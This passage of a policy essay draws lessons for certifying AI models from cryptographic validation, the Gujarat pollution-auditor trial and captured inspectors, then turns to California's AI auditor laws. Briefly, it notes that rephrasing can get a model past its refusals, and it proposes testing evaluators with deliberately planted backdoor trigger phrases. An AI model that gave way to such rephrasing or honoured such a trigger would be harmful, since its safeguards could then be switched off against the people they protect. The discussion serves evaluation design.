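where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes (126 of them for the common 2048-bit keys), and *k* and *a* vary from key to key. Numbers of this form are much rarer than primes in general, so an attacker has far fewer to search.

Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic noticed the pattern by studying large numbers of keys the chips had generated. They told Infineon in February 2017 and went public on 16 October. A test could identify a vulnerable key from its public half in less than a second. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core. A 2048-bit key would take about 140 years, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented processors and finish quickly for perhaps $20,000 to $40,000.

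The flawed software had been in use since at least 2012 in laptops, security keys and identity cards. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards in November 2017. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140-2 validation, and some had high-level certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

Testing the finished keys one at a time could not have revealed the problem, since each was built from two genuine primes and worked correctly. Someone had to compare many keys or check whether the method for generating them was safe. The Masaryk researchers found the problem without Infineon's source code, which makes the certifiers harder to excuse, although Infineon's method was unusual and academic cryptographers had also missed the problem for years.

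Certified products often turn out to have flaws. Mariia Bakhtina of the same university told Help Net Security (*Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, 2026) that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities her team matched to certified products became public after certification. The other four in ten are more troubling because they were apparently already public when the certificate was issued. However, most of the team's data concerns Common Criteria, and a vulnerability may affect a part of the product that the certificate doesn't cover.

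### What the laboratories catch

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from its early years. Around 2002 NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of the first 164 modules they tested, and documentation errors in 158. They also found security flaws in 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms. Vendors had to correct these problems before getting a certificate, and most had presumably thought their products were ready.

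These figures are old, come from the programme itself and do not indicate how serious the flaws were. They still show that testing caught many ordinary mistakes by companies that had good reason to avoid them. Some vendors would also have improved their products before applying, and a count of failures misses those improvements. 808bits' blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) criticises how buyers interpret the certificates, but it credits the programme with driving out a generation of "snake-oil crypto" and defends the purchasing rule as a sensible minimum.

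The programme is good at finding departures from a standard but poor at finding dangers that the standard's writers overlooked or introduced, such as ROCA and the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. How useful a similar programme would be for AI depends on which kind of failure is more common there.

### Private laboratories and a public reviewer for AI

An AI safety institute could copy NIST's arrangement. Private evaluators would test models, and the institute would read their reports and issue the certificates. This would suit a small institute, since about 15 people in NIST's program review the work of 23 laboratories. Because these reviewers see every report, they can notice when one laboratory is less thorough than the others. Private firms could hire more evaluators as demand grew, without waiting for a government budget.

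The institute could still become a bottleneck, as NIST did. A 377-day queue would outlast several generations of frontier models, and a developer might be unwilling to delay a release even for 25 days of active review. If the institute responded with lighter reviews, as NIST did in 2024, it would be certifying models based on evidence it had barely examined. It would need enough reviewers from the start, or a rule that limited full reviews to the most dangerous models.

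Judging the test results would also be harder. An encryption algorithm has one right output for each input, but a model can refuse a dangerous request a hundred times and comply when someone rephrases it. A reviewer who only reads the report can notice a missing test but cannot tell whether the evaluators were skilled at getting around the model's safeguards. The institute would therefore have to repeat some tests itself, so it would still need its research, technical staff and access to models.

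Applicants would try to keep the assessment narrow. Lawlor advises vendors to define the "smallest usable boundary" for their module, because a larger one costs more to test and earns no extra credit. An AI developer could follow the same advice and submit a model without the software tools and memory that customers will give it. The institute would have to set the boundary itself, or the certificate would not cover the system that buyers use.

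Dual_EC_DRBG is a warning especially for CAISI, given its focus on national security. An agency that had found a way around a model's safeguards might want to keep it secret and use it against foreign users of the model, while the institute certified the model as secure. NIST could have reduced the risk in 2006 by requiring a public explanation of how the NSA chose the two points. An AI institute can't be that open about every test, because publishing a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone make them. The institute could let cleared experts from outside the security agencies examine such tests, but the public would have to trust those experts.

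The purchasing rule would be easier to copy. A government could refuse to buy uncertified models without creating a regulator or a licensing system, and developers that wanted its contracts would have a reason to seek certification. But a developer could still release an uncertified model to everyone else. A flawed cryptographic module mostly endangers the people who rely on it, so a rule for buyers protects many of those at risk. A model that helps a stranger attack a hospital endangers people who never bought it, and protecting them would require a regulator with power over the developer.

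Under NIST's arrangement, the vendor also chooses and pays its laboratory. Government reviewers can reject a careless report, but they will struggle to notice when a careful report leaves out a bad result.

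## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat pollution experiment

A company that chooses and pays its assessor, as NIST's vendors do and PIP did, can replace an assessor who is strict. Four economists measured how much this distorts results in the Indian state of Gujarat by randomly selecting some factories and changing how they got their pollution auditors.

### When a false report pays

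Suppose an auditor is checking a factory that pollutes more than the law allows. It can measure the emissions and report them, or it can skip the measurements and write down a figure below the limit. The false report saves money and pleases the client, but the auditor may lose its licence if the regulator finds out. On money alone, the auditor does better by lying if

*s* + *r* × *V* > *q* × *L*

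Here *s* is the cost of the skipped measurements, *r* is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the auditor's expected future profit from that client. *q* is the chance that the regulator detects a false report, and *L* is what losing the licence would cost the auditor.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that measuring costs the auditor $3,000. An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, and the client is worth $20,000 in future profit. The regulator catches one false report in fifty, and the auditor then loses its licence, which would cost it $50,000. Lying gains the auditor an expected $13,000 ($3,000 saved on measuring and $10,000 in future profit), against an expected penalty of $1,000.

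| Arrangement | Gain from lying | Expected penalty | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses the auditor; 2% chance of detection | $13,000 | $1,000 | False |
| Regulator assigns the auditor at a fixed fee; 2% chance of detection | $3,000 | $1,000 | False |
| Factory chooses the auditor; re-checks raise detection to 20% | $13,000 | $10,000 | False |
| Regulator assigns the auditor and re-checks its work | $3,000 | $10,000 | Honest |

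With these figures, neither reform is enough alone. If the regulator only assigns the auditor, an honest report no longer loses business, but the auditor can still save money by skipping the measurements. If the regulator only re-checks the audits, the auditor still gains more from keeping the client than it risks by lying. With both reforms, a factory would have to offer a bribe of more than $7,000 to make lying worthwhile for the auditor.

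A heavier penalty could also work, but with a 2 per cent chance of detection it would have to exceed $650,000. Paying auditors more can backfire if the factory chooses its auditor, because a more profitable contract gives the auditor more to lose by being honest. Higher pay helps once someone else assigns the work and checks it, because the auditor then has a more valuable licence to lose.

The model leaves out professional pride and the fear of lawsuits, which will lead some auditors to report honestly even when lying is more profitable. It also assumes that the regulator can recognise a false report, which is much easier for factory smoke than for AI.

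### The trial

Gujarat's High Court introduced private pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that look strict. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row. The board can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports. A plant that files no report risks being closed and losing its water and electricity.

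But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants in the trial's control group reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up, but lost the case.

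The economists worked with the board to redesign the system. They took plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly put half of them in a treatment group. After they had removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups, 473 remained, of which 233 were in the treatment group. The other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the treatment plants had a different system:

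1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
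4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, so the economists could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution in both groups again.

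### Readings just below the limit

One pollutant, suspended particulate matter (the fine dust and droplets from a boiler's chimney), had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

| Plants with particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
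|---|---|---|
| Control group | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment group | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. If the auditors' readings had clustered because factories cleaned up just enough to comply, or because the state had set the limit where most factories already were, the back-checks would have clustered there too. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that making up a reading just below the limit cost less than measuring, even for a plant that would have passed easily.

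Across all the pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster in the treatment group shows.

Nine audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant. This is the most useful result for designing a certification system, because it largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest auditors. Firms that filed false reports for plants that had hired them could evidently audit properly under other terms.

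However, the original system was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. A laboratory such as UL's, which does run its tests, has less room to improve, so the 80 per cent figure does not indicate what independent payment would achieve there.

### The effect on pollution

Accurate reports also led some plants to pollute less. Average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

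The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the economists capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction in pollution fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations, but the lower figures are a reasonable guide to the reduction that a more typical group of factories might show.

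The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution but still exceeded the limit, because of how the board enforced it. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty, and mostly did not elsewhere. This supports the argument that a certifier needs a regulator that will act on its findings.

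Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures "far from definitive". The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have found ways to collude with the people doing the back-checks.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial doesn't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the economists thought some of the changes would be useless alone. For example, a back-check does little if an auditor with a reputation for leniency still attracts more clients.

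Reported pollution at treatment plants fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. The factories are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, so the bonuses probably made auditors more accurate. But all the treatment auditors got the bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed then may have caused the jump. The evidence that back-checks improved accuracy is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

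Higher pay alone does not explain the result. Audit firms working in both groups had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they were less accurate at the control plants. Governments that want the trial's results therefore have no good basis for adopting only the cheapest component.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a funder of the study, reports that the board approved changes to its scheme in 2012. New guidelines from January 2015 assign auditors to plants at random and end negotiation between them, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. J-PAL reports that the board's software has made the assignments since March 2015, so officials cannot steer a plant towards a friendly auditor, and that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. A fixed fee should protect the auditor about as well as a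 central pool does, as long as the plant cannot withhold it after a bad report.

India now requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random across the whole country, under the Environment Audit Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company that runs the project, among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails, so a lenient inspector can still override an honest auditor.

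Italy made a similar change for the auditors of town accounts. Mayors appointed them until 2011, and since then the state has assigned them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement was greatest where the risk of capture had been highest. It was also greater where the auditors had more expertise, so competence still mattered once auditors were independent.

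### Car inspectors, rating agencies and Boeing

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages competed by being lenient. Garages had a strong reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and most of these garages earn far more from repairs than from tests.

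Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed now passed. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

The economists could not assign competitors to garages at random, and garages in busy areas might be better at repairing cars. Two comparisons make this explanation unlikely. Police forces, universities and other organisations that test only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also largely confined to cars built before 2001, whose test rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's computer records.

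In 2010 New York made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages and revoked 66 licences. Fixed prices and regular checks were therefore not enough while drivers could choose their inspector. A government that licensed many AI auditors and let developers pick among them could have the same problem, and more competition among auditors might make it worse.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds and other securities chose and paid the agencies that rated how likely they were to repay. The agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-based securities that later lost much of their value. Falling house prices and poor forecasting would have caused some of those errors under any payment system, so studies have looked for differences in the ratings that the fees could explain.

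Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that both assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues add a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

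None of these studies randomly changed who paid, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but they all point the same way. The reforms that followed mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agency. In 2008, for example, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to payment up front. That stops an issuer from withholding the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

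The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, authorizes some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the company's aircraft meet FAA requirements. These employees depend on Boeing for their salaries. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House Transportation Committee investigated and documented several cases in which these employees failed to give the FAA important safety information, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site.

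The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the certification unit, one in June 2019 and one in March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). Both letters came after the two crashes, but the issue had been raised earlier. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section on a 2016 survey about undue pressure.

Besides the pressure on these employees, the committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). Those managers worked for the government and Boeing did not pay them, so taking the certification work away from Boeing's employees would not have protected the FAA's experts from them.

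### Back-checking an AI evaluator

Gujarat's engineering colleges could catch a false report because two competent teams can each measure how much dust a chimney gives off. A regulator could similarly rerun some of an AI evaluator's tests on the same version of a model with the same settings, which would expose invented scores. If the regulator also ran tests of its own choosing, it could find a bad result that the evaluator had left out of an otherwise careful report.

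Repeating a test doesn't show whether it was a good test. If two evaluators fail to get a model to help with a weapon, their results agree, but both may be wrong. If the second evaluator succeeds, the first may have been dishonest, unskilled or unlucky. The Gujarat experiment could average out bad luck over many readings of eight or nine pollutants, but an AI evaluator who misses one dangerous ability may not get another chance to find it. A bonus for matching the second evaluator could even discourage evaluators from trying unusual methods.

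A government could partly get around this by creating a fault itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI safety institute could train a model with a hidden weakness, such as a phrase that turns off its safeguards, and give it to evaluators without identifying it. Evaluators who missed the weakness would lose pay or future work. This would test skill as well as honesty, though only for the kinds of fault the institute knew how to plant.

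A cluster of scores just below a limit would be harder to use as evidence of cheating in AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat. The Gujarat economists had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, while frontier developers release only a few models a year. A developer could also legitimately adjust a model until it narrowly passed. A very low price would be a better warning sign. If an evaluator charges less than the computing and specialist staff for the required tests would cost, it is probably not running all of them.

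### Too few auditors to assign at random

Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial in its first year and 34 in its second, and more of them wanted the assigned work than the researchers needed. They all did much the same job, whereas evaluators of frontier models are fewer and more specialised. A team that is good at finding software vulnerabilities may know nothing about virology. Any law that assigned auditors to AI developers, as some American proposals would, might therefore need a separate list of auditors for each kind of risk. If a list had only two names, the developer could easily guess which auditor it would get, and would soon meet the same people again.

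Changing evaluators often would also waste knowledge, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work and to arrange secure access to an unreleased model. Duflo and colleagues note the same problem for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest assignments longer than one year. A term of two or three years that the developer could not cut short would keep most of the evaluator's independence. The evaluator would have little reason to please the developer, as long as the developer had no say over the evaluator's next assignment and could not hire it for other work during the term.

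Each auditor in Gujarat could serve many factories, but there are few AI developers, so an evaluator may depend heavily on one of them. Suppose an evaluator would lose $250,000 if it lost its licence, including $200,000 in future profit from one developer. If the other figures from the earlier example stay the same, the regulator would have to detect more than 41 per cent of false reports to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting.

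Pooled payment does not need a large market. Each developer could pay a fixed charge into a fund, and a public body would use the fund to hire evaluators, even if only one was qualified. The charge would have to cover the real cost of the tests, and developers would have to pay it whatever the result. But a sole evaluator would have little fear of losing its licence, because the public body could not replace it.

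### An institute without fees

A tax-funded institute could do the tests itself without charging developers. In the model, this removes the profit from repeat business, but an institute that relies on voluntary access could still lose that access by reporting a failure. Its staff may hope to work for a developer, and a minister who wants the developer's investment could overrule them, much as the FAA's managers overruled their experts.

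Government scientists also have less to fear from a back-check than private auditors do, because nobody is likely to take away their institute's licence. An outsider would still need to test a sample of the models the institute had passed. An institute in another country could do this if it had its own access to the models and its government were willing to embarrass an ally.

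## California's verification law and the federal FRONTIER Act

Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, leave the auditing of AI systems to independent private organisations rather than a public institute. A state agency decides which organisations are qualified. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, also relies on private verifiers, which government would license. Under this design, an AI safety institute could license the verifiers instead of assessing every model itself, if a legislature gave it the power.

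### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments lacked the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Their alternative was a market in regulation, which would work roughly as follows:

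1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy regulation from one of these private regulators, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

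A private regulator would have more freedom than an EU notified body, which applies requirements that legislators and standards committees have written. One regulator might monitor a car's software continuously while a competitor relied on test drives. Clark and Hadfield expected competition between regulators to produce better and cheaper methods. But companies may prefer the least demanding regulator, as New York's drivers seem to have preferred lenient garages, so the scheme depends on the government catching lenient regulators.

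A government can judge a private regulator of car safety by its results because it can count crashes. It cannot wait to count the biological weapons attacks that an AI model makes possible, so it would have to judge the regulator's methods before anything went wrong. That would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, according to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then turned it into something close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. Each organization would have had its own plan for keeping the models' risks acceptable, and could have withdrawn certificates from models that stopped meeting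 its requirements.

| | First AI version | Version of July 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private body | Attorney general, for three years at a time | Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Who sets the requirements for AI systems | The private body, in a plan the attorney general accepts | A new state commission, at a minimum and an advanced level | No new state standard; auditors use existing ones where they can |
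| What the private body does | Certifies models and applications | Audits against the commission's standards | Audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Effect in a lawsuit | A defence; in a later draft, a presumption of reasonable care | Relevant, but not conclusive | Relevant, but not conclusive |

The last row mattered to developers. Suppose a certified model helps an intruder shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient hurt by the shutdown sues the developer. Under the first AI version, the certificate was an affirmative defence, so the developer could have escaped liability by proving that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The next draft created a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the patient produced enough evidence to the contrary.

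The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the patient, because the clause applies whatever the audit's result, and a report listing faults that the developer never fixed would be damaging evidence.

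Removing the legal defence from SB 813 was probably right. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been worth most to a careless developer, who would have looked for the easiest certifier. But SB 813 is voluntary and legal protection was its main incentive, so developers now have much less reason to hire an approved auditor unless their customers, insurers or another law require one.

### Registration and designation

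AB 1405 and SB 813 create two levels of approval for auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). IVOs must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing ways to measure them.

Registration is mostly a disclosure requirement. Under the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor gives the agency its contact details, qualifications, a description of its services and the procedure it follows. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. It also sets up a way to report misconduct. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

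An organisation applying to become an IVO must also send the agency its proposed tests and methods. The agency has to consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of matters such as false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

The independence rules cover several of the problems that earlier certifiers had:

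- An IVO can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. One of the notified bodies in the hip-replacement investigation would have broken this rule.
- Auditors cannot assess their own work, and a person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit in the previous 12 months cannot join the audit team.
- An individual auditor cannot look for or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of AB 1405 also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban, so an auditor can finish a report on Friday and start work for the developer on Monday.

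Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of most of these, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This gives the state a supply of experienced auditors with an existing regulator. An accountant's training is useful for checking whether a company follows its procedures, but much less useful for finding ways around a model's safeguards.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed to evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess as a possible conflict of interest. California's rule on fees stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which was the central problem in Gujarat.

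### An audit that the public may never see

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. For a large frontier developer, that includes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone acted on the results. This is closer to certifying a management system than a product. An evaluator who only measures whether a model can hack into a bank may not be conducting a covered audit.

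The auditor gives the company a report, which must cover the results, measures to fix any faults, and the audit's limits, including gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This last requirement is valuable because the report would record that a developer had withheld its most capable model. However, neither law requires the company or the auditor to publish the report or send it to the state. An IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature must describe its methods, changes in its funding and governance, and changes to the information in its application, but it does not have to include what the IVO found.

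In this respect California's laws are weaker than NIST's programme for cryptographic modules, in which a government reviewer reads every file. They are also weaker than Illinois's SB 315. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) says that under the Illinois bill, large frontier developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, state officials could see the reports, and companies would have to publish summaries. The Illinois legislature had passed the bill by July 2026, and the governor had indicated he would sign it.

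SB 813 also confirms that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that on 10 September Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 1119, which does require operators of companion chatbots to obtain independent child-safety audits.

### Earlier deadlines and a tougher proposal

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought both dates forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and the registry by 1 December 2027. AB 1405's ban on unregistered people conducting covered audits still takes effect on 1 January 2029, so auditors will be able to register for about a year before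 they have to.

The order also asked the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside the offices of frontier developers. The proposals in the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would replace much of the voluntary scheme. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, were two of the four experts who advised on the report.

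Under the recommendations on auditors reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, because they wanted the developers to keep working with them.

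State assignment would deal with that pressure more directly than anything in the signed laws. It would also remove the customer's choice of auditor, which a regulatory market depends on. Auditors could still compete, but they would have to impress the officials who assigned the work, and those officials would need to know which auditors were good. The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would pay for CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, rather than a common fund like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors.

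These are only recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide whether to sign them.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It shows how a federal licensing scheme might work, but the FRONTIER Act's terms may differ.

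According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the draft would require a large frontier developer to hire a licensed IVO every six months. The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the Act and whether its policies for monitoring and reducing risk were adequate. The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to staff, records and unredacted documents. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences, set the rules on conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licence of an IVO that broke them.

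Unlike California's agency, the centre would also receive the audit results. It could refer problems to the attorney general or another federal agency, and would publish periodic summaries of the audit findings. The draft therefore assigns assessment, licensing and enforcement to different bodies, much as the proposal for certifying institutes does. The centre would license private firms while continuing to evaluate models itself.

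The bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would instead make review by the NSA compulsory. The NSA does not need a developer's repeat business, and it can use classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. But it has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret, as the history of Dual_EC_DRBG suggests, and every developer would have to wait for the same agency. Licensed private verifiers could share the work, but someone would then have to oversee more assessors.

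The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI" before the June 2026 order ruled out compulsory licensing. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

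The accord can't be legally enforced, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. Still, the accord makes a verification law a little easier to pass, because the companies have accepted in principle that an outsider should audit them, and the law could license the auditors without licensing the models.

### Who would do the work

Industry groups have objected that there are too few competent auditors. The Assembly committee quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits. These groups represent companies that would have to pay for the audits, but evaluators partly agree. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more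 than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported both bills, replied that the lack of standards was a reason to start building the system. This argument has merit, since few people will train as auditors for work that no law requires and no customer buys. UL grew because insurers wanted its reports, but that took decades. If California made verification compulsory within a year or two, the likely result would be a queue, as happened with Europe's medical devices, or shallow audits by firms new to the field.

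The signed laws could discourage small evaluators. In August 2025 the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The upper figure is about what the federal AI testing centre receives for all its work. Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if 50 auditors had to cover the full estimated cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a non-profit with a few dozen researchers.

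Non-profits also have to find money for the evaluations. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them. Saurous's remark about soft pressure shows that turning down fees does not make an evaluator fully independent, because a developer can still withhold its next model. Anthropic suggested government grants or pooled funding in its proposal for federal regulation. It also wanted evaluators to publish a review of each developer's latest risk report, including any claims they disagreed with. A right to publish would give an evaluator some protection from soft pressure, because the developer could not suppress a critical review.

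Another objection concerns who writes the standards. Even with a market in verifiers, a public body still has to decide what they verify. The July version of SB 813 would have given that job to a commission of seven people, and the Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, power grids and every other field that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission, which met the objection but left auditors to apply "widely recognized industry standards", to the extent that suitable ones exist. By November the state's report again recommended that California set standards.

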